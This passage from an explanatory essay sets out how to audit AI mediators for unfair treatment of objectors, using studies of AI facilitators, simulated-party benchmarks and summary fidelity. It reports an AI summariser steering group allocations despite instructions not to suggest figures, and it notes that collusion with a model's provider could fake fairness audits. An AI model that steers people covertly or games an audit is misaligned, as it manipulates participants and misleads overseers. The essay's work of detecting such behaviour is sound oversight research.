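| "I felt heard", out of 5 | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality in messages (0 means equal) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |

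Neither style raised consensus significantly, but there was little room for improvement because at least half of the groups without a facilitator reached a perfect score. The AI did change what groups agreed on, which Parisi and colleagues call steering. They hadn't planned to test for it, and with nine charities and two styles, about one of the 18 comparisons would look significant by chance. The two shifts in the table were well beyond the threshold for significance.

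The summarising AI was instructed not to suggest any figures, but it seems to have steered groups by repeating figures that members had already mentioned. A conversation from the other experiment shows how this can happen. One member wanted to give 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another preferred a 50/50/0 split but was willing to change. The AI mentioned 40/40/20 in one message and 50/50/0 in five. It asked whether anyone wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans, then asked the members one by one to confirm 50/50/0, and they did. Nobody in that group felt strongly, but a lone objector's proposal could be dropped in the same way.

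Participants tended to prefer the rounds with an AI, and many said this was because it had included everyone. Nobody who preferred having no facilitator gave that reason. Yet participants' ratings of how heard they felt were no higher with the AI, and their contributions were about as unequal as without it. Parisi and colleagues call this an illusion of inclusion. Counting messages is a crude test, since a quiet person may write no more than before but be listened to more closely. Still, Córdova and colleagues found something similar in their hiring experiment. With an AI facilitator, a group's odds of voting unanimously were more than four times as high, but the amount each member wrote was about as unequal as without one.

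The charity groups had little to fight over, and no member stood to lose money. Parisi and colleagues think facilitation may have larger effects where interests really conflict, so the 5.5-point figure isn't a reliable estimate of how far an AI could steer a dispute over a lift.

### Why satisfaction surveys can't be the test

No member of a charity group could have noticed that the group gave 5.5 points less to the women's fund than it would have given without the AI. The shift appears only when someone compares many groups. Similarly, the ground-floor owner can report whether the mediator was polite and let her finish, but she can't see how her one dispute would have ended otherwise.

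Surveys also miss rewording that a participant didn't notice, as in the prison meeting, and averages can hide one unhappy person, as GUIDE's friction scores might. Parisi and colleagues found that the more a participant cared about how the group divided the money, the less likely they were to prefer having no facilitator (a correlation of −0.32). If disputes follow the same pattern, the people with the most to lose will often welcome an AI mediator most, and they may rate it well even when it is steering them.

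Ratings are more useful for detecting poor treatment of objectors than for ruling it out. If objectors consistently rate a mediator much lower than the other people in the same disputes do, something is probably wrong. But even if objectors rate it highly, the mediator may have kept them from getting a better deal.

### Benchmarks with simulated parties

Developers often test mediators on benchmarks in which language models play the people in dispute. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses six negotiation exercises from Harvard Law School. *SoCRATES* (Yun, Park and colleagues, 2026) bases 40 disputes on real public conflicts and keeps only those that the simulated parties repeatedly failed to settle on their own. *CC-MEDIATION* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates 1,661 conversations between two people from different cultures whose values clash.

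| Benchmark | What counts as success | Main result | Does it measure the objector's own outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMediate | The parties' statements show more agreement | With competitive parties, agreement rose by 10.7 points with the better mediator and 6.8 with none | No |
| SoCRATES | The mediator closes part of the gap to full agreement | The best of eight models closed 34.4% of the gap | No |
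| CC-Mediation | The person the mediator addresses becomes more accepting of cultural difference | Untrained models chose the right moment to step in 11% to 36% of the time | No |

In ProMediate, a judge model reads what the parties say and scores the agreement between each pair from 0 to 1. The benchmark averages these scores and compares the last ten turns with the first ten. The average doesn't show whether an objector was compensated or simply gave up. If the five owners took part, they would form ten pairs, six of which contain only upper owners. If the upper owners agree completely among themselves and not at all with the ground-floor owner, the score is 0.6. It rises to 1 whether she accepts the lift in return for a payment of 12 from her neighbours or gives up and accepts a loss of 30.

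A mediator can also score lower for doing its job. In *PROMEDIATE*, agreement often fell right after messages that the judge model considered skilful. The paper attributes this partly to some parties resisting good suggestions and partly to the mediator bringing hidden disagreements into the open. When the simulated parties preferred to avoid difficult topics, agreement rose by 17.5 points without a mediator and by only 13 to 14 with one. The mediators might have done harm, or they might have stopped the parties from agreeing too soon.

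SoCRATES compares each dispute with a run that has no mediator:

consensus gain = (agreement with mediator − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

Yun and colleagues measured how much of the gap to full agreement a mediator closed. If agreement is 0.6 without a mediator and 0.74 with one, the mediator has closed 35% of the gap. Gains fell by 19 to 64 points, depending on the model, when the parties were competitive, and by 14 to 67 points when they put other people's interests first. Several of the eight models were small, so stronger models may do better. Each simulated party has private priorities and a fallback if the talks fail, which could have been used to measure how well that party did, but the study scored agreement instead and left fairness and satisfaction for later work.

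CC-Mediation places the person the mediator addresses on a six-stage scale, from denying that cultures differ to feeling at home in more than one. Its main score is roughly the average number of stages that person has moved, over the turns after the mediator speaks:

progress = average of (stage at each later turn − stage before the mediator spoke)

Without guidance on the stages, six models scored between 0.68 and 1.44. On this measure, someone who listens carefully but keeps their view counts as a failure. Lee, Zhang and colleagues warn that people may appear to accept only to save face, and that nobody should use the scale to suppress legitimate disagreement.

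### Simulated people and real ones

Simulated participants may also give in at a different rate from real ones. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) took 100 groups of people who had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each person with an AI agent that began with that person's answer. About 20% of the people had never posted a message, compared with 0.2% of the agents. In the 45 groups where everyone had spoken, 51% of the human groups ended in full agreement, while the agents reached it in 85% of these groups in an ordinary chat mode and 96% in a reasoning mode.

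More agreement didn't make the agents right. When Shao reworded the puzzle so that they couldn't recognise it, groups in reasoning mode still agreed 99% of the time, and 74% of all the groups settled on a wrong answer. The main results come from a single model, and Shao mentions a subjective task on which the agents agreed too little. Simulations can therefore overstate or understate agreement, so a developer can't correct a result just by subtracting 40 points.

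*Beyond Static Responses* (2025) describes debates that included both people and older AI agents, in which the agents changed their views more often than the people did and persuaded others less. A simulated ground-floor owner with both tendencies would give up too early and win too few concessions. Yun and colleagues checked that their simulated parties became more irritable when instructed to, but this doesn't show that the simulated parties behave like irritable people. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) points out that researchers have not rigorously validated how models behave in emotionally charged settings.

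Simulated disputes are useful for comparing how a mediator treats two people in the same position, but they are much weaker evidence of what a real objector would accept.

### Do AI summaries keep minority views?

The largest test of this, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), uses DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from Americans on ten public questions. Another 4,500 people wrote their own opinions and rated how well an AI summary represented them. The researchers trained a judge model on these ratings and used it to score summaries by 18 language models from 0 to 1.

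To test how well summaries represent minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions on tariffs and another 1,000 on how AI changes people's lives, and asked each writer whether most Americans would disagree with them. Every model's summaries represented the self-described minority less well. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. For comparison, the best and worst of the 18 models differed by only 0.07 in overall quality. When the researchers divided the opinions at random instead, the gap almost disappeared.

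They then defined the minority differently, using software to find opinions that were unusual in content. On average, most of the models also represented this minority less well, but fewer than 10% of the people in either minority belonged to both. Some people felt alone in holding common views, and others had unusual views without knowing it. An auditor who picks the wrong definition could therefore check the wrong people. For a mediator, it makes more sense to define objectors by what they stand to lose.

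The judge model has limits too. Its scores correlated only moderately with people's ratings, at about 0.48, though this was much better than the general-purpose models' scores. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds that minority views are often scarce in the text that models learn from. A judge model may misjudge those views as a result, so people should check a sample of its scores.

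### An audit in five steps

The audit proposed below focuses on objectors, and nobody has tried it as a whole. The auditor should test the mediator exactly as the convenor has set it up, with the same instructions, because these may be what biases the mediator.

**1. Swap the roles.** The auditor writes two versions of a case. In one, four owners want to install a lift and the ground-floor owner would lose from it. In the other, the building already has a lift, four owners want to remove it and the fourth-floor owner would lose. The gains and losses stay the same size, and every owner makes one doubtful claim, so a fair mediator would challenge everyone equally. The auditor runs both versions and counts the challenges:

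pressure = challenges to the objector − average challenges to each other owner

bias against objectors = (pressure in version 1 + pressure in version 2) / 2

bias towards lifts = (pressure in version 1 − pressure in version 2) / 2

Suppose the pressure is 5 when the objector opposes a lift and 3 when she wants to keep one. The bias against objectors is then 4 and the bias towards lifts is 1, so this mediator's main fault is pressing whoever is outnumbered.

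**2. Change the wording but not the interests.** The auditor rewrites the ground-floor owner's messages in halting English, or gives her a different name, and leaves everything else alone. *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) uses paired prompts like these to study how the quality of a model's advice varies with the user's identity. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that changing only the name of a country can shift a model's judgements. For a mediator, the measure could be the payment it suggests for her:

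wording effect = average payment in the changed version − average payment in the original

A model can give different answers to the same input, so a difference in a single case means little without repeated runs, as *Instability Floors* (2026) explains in an audit of medical AI. Suppose the mediator suggests 12, 10 and 14 in three runs of the original, and 8, 11 and 8 in three runs of the halting version. The averages are 12 and 9, so the effect is −3. But an auditor who ran each version only once might have seen 10 and 11 and concluded that halting English helped her.

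**3. Compare the objector's result with no mediation.** The auditor first needs a score for how well each person did. Hale and Gratch multiplied the points a person had put on each issue by how well they did on it, from 0 to 1, and added up the results:

result = *w*₁*ℓ*₁ + *w*₂*ℓ*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*ℓ*ₖ

Here *w* is the number of points a participant puts on an issue and *ℓ* is the level achieved. A seller in the jersey dispute might put 40 points on refusing a refund, 30 on getting the buyer's review removed, 15 on keeping their own review and 15 on an apology. If they give a full refund, keep their own review up and get the buyer's removed, but receive no apology, they score 45. Hale and Gratch gave a walkout 0. But if walking away left things as they were, this seller would keep the money and their own review, worth 55 points. Auditors should score a walkout at what the person would actually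 get, or they will credit the mediator for deals that leave an objector worse off than walking away.

The auditor then assigns groups at random to have the mediator or not:

effect on objectors = objectors' average result with the mediator − their average result without it

Suppose that without a mediator, half the buildings adopt the original lift plan and half do nothing. With a mediator, 80% adopt the original plan and 20% adopt the package that pays the ground-floor owner 12 and leaves her 2 better off.

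| Average result | Without mediator | With mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-floor owner | −15 | −23.6 |
| Four upper owners together | 25 | 43.6 |
| Whole building | 10 | 20 |

If everyone signs, this mediator gets a perfect score for agreement and the average building does twice as well, but the effect on objectors is −8.6. The auditor should also check for steering by comparing how often each option wins with and without the mediator, much as Parisi and colleagues compared each charity's average share.

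**4. Two readers compare the summary with what people said.** They list the points each person made and mark which ones appear in the summary. If the ground-floor owner says that others would gain at her expense, a summary that mentions only "concerns about light" has left out her point.

coverage gap = share of the majority's points kept − share of the objector's points kept

If the summary keeps seven of the neighbours' eight points and two of her four, the gap is 37.5 percentage points.

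**5. Let objectors contest the record.** Before the summary becomes final, each participant sees it beside their own words and can challenge it. A person with no stake decides, and an objector who loses can still attach a statement. Few people may use this right, so the auditor should also look for errors that nobody contested:

missed errors = errors only the auditor found / all errors found

If objectors catch 6 errors and the auditor finds another 14, the objectors missed 70% of the 20 known errors. A low number of complaints would then be weak evidence of the record's quality.

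### How many disputes an audit needs

Parisi and colleagues used a standard formula to decide how many groups they needed when each group tried both conditions:

*G* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *d*², rounded up

The effect size, *d*, is the average difference between the conditions divided by the standard deviation of the differences. *z*₁ depends on how much risk of a false alarm the researchers accept, and *z*₂ on how sure they want to be of detecting a real difference. Using this formula, they calculated that they needed 86 groups in one experiment and 264 in the other, but only 68 and 225 finished. The experiments were therefore somewhat more likely than planned to miss a small effect on consensus.

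Suppose an auditor wants to detect a wording effect of 1, and the effect varies between cases with a standard deviation of 5 (both in thousands). Then *d* is 1/5, or 0.2. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real effect, *z*₁ is 1.960 and *z*₂ is 0.842.

*G* = (1.960 + 0.842)² / 0.2² = 196.3, so 197 cases

The auditor has to run each case in both versions, but that takes only computer time. A small audit can easily miss a problem. With 20 cases, the auditor would have an 80% chance of catching an effect only if *d* were at least 0.63, about three times as large.

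The comparison with no mediation takes many more disputes. The charity groups could try every condition because they got new charities each round, but five neighbours can't settle the same dispute twice. So the auditor has to compare different groups, which doubles the number needed in each condition. For a *d* of 0.2, the auditor needs 393 disputes with the mediator and 393 without, or 786 in all.

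Each of those disputes also needs an objector:

disputes needed = disputes with an objector needed / share of disputes that have one

If 5% of a mediator's cases have an objector, the auditor needs 15,720 disputes. If a tenth of those objectors write in a second language, the auditor would need 157,200 disputes to study them alone. A service that handles a few hundred cases a year would take decades to reach the first number and centuries to reach the second.

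Staging disputes with paid volunteers is cheaper, because every group can have an objector. At the charity study's $15 an hour and average session of about 53 minutes, 786 groups of five would cost about $52,000 in pay, plus whatever money they bargain over. The auditor shouldn't save money by filling seats with AI agents. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a description game at first resisted expressions from partners they took to be AI, but gradually conformed.

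### Confidentiality and the choice of auditor

The most useful evidence about an objector is often what she told the mediator in private. If she knows that an auditor will read it, she may say less, and the mediator will have less to work with. Removing her name doesn't help much if other details identify her, such as living in the building's only ground-floor flat.

Role swaps and changes of wording avoid this problem because they can use invented cases. For real disputes, the auditor should ask each participant's permission after the mediation ends and explain that refusing won't affect the agreement. To read private messages, the auditor needs permission from the person who wrote them. The people who give permission may not be typical, since an objector who felt cornered might want nothing more to do with the mediator. The auditor should report how many objectors refused and, if it can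 do so without reading their messages, compare their outcomes with those of objectors who gave permission.

Another option is to check the records inside the mediator's secure system and release only aggregate figures, such as the average coverage gap over 200 disputes. The convenor should never see results for a single case. Where the law requires a mediator to keep records, these limits should apply to those records too.

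The developer should run the replay tests before every update, since it can do so quickly and fix what it finds. But the developer profits from a good result, and the convenor may have written the instructions that caused a bad one, so someone independent of both should run the full audit. This auditor should choose the cases, have access to the convenor's instructions and publish the results. Owners who might be outvoted should help choose the auditor, because a majority has little reason to look for this kind of fault.

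Several auditors could share the work. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors question the same model separately and exchange only statistics, which would suit confidential disputes. It also warns that an auditor who colludes with the model's provider could send false figures to make the model look fair. Suppose a tenants' union and a mediators' association report coverage gaps of 10 and 12 points, and a dishonest third auditor reports 0. The average is 7.3 but the median is 10, so using the median limits the damage. The median wouldn't help if two of the three were dishonest, so the developer shouldn't choose or pay the auditors directly.
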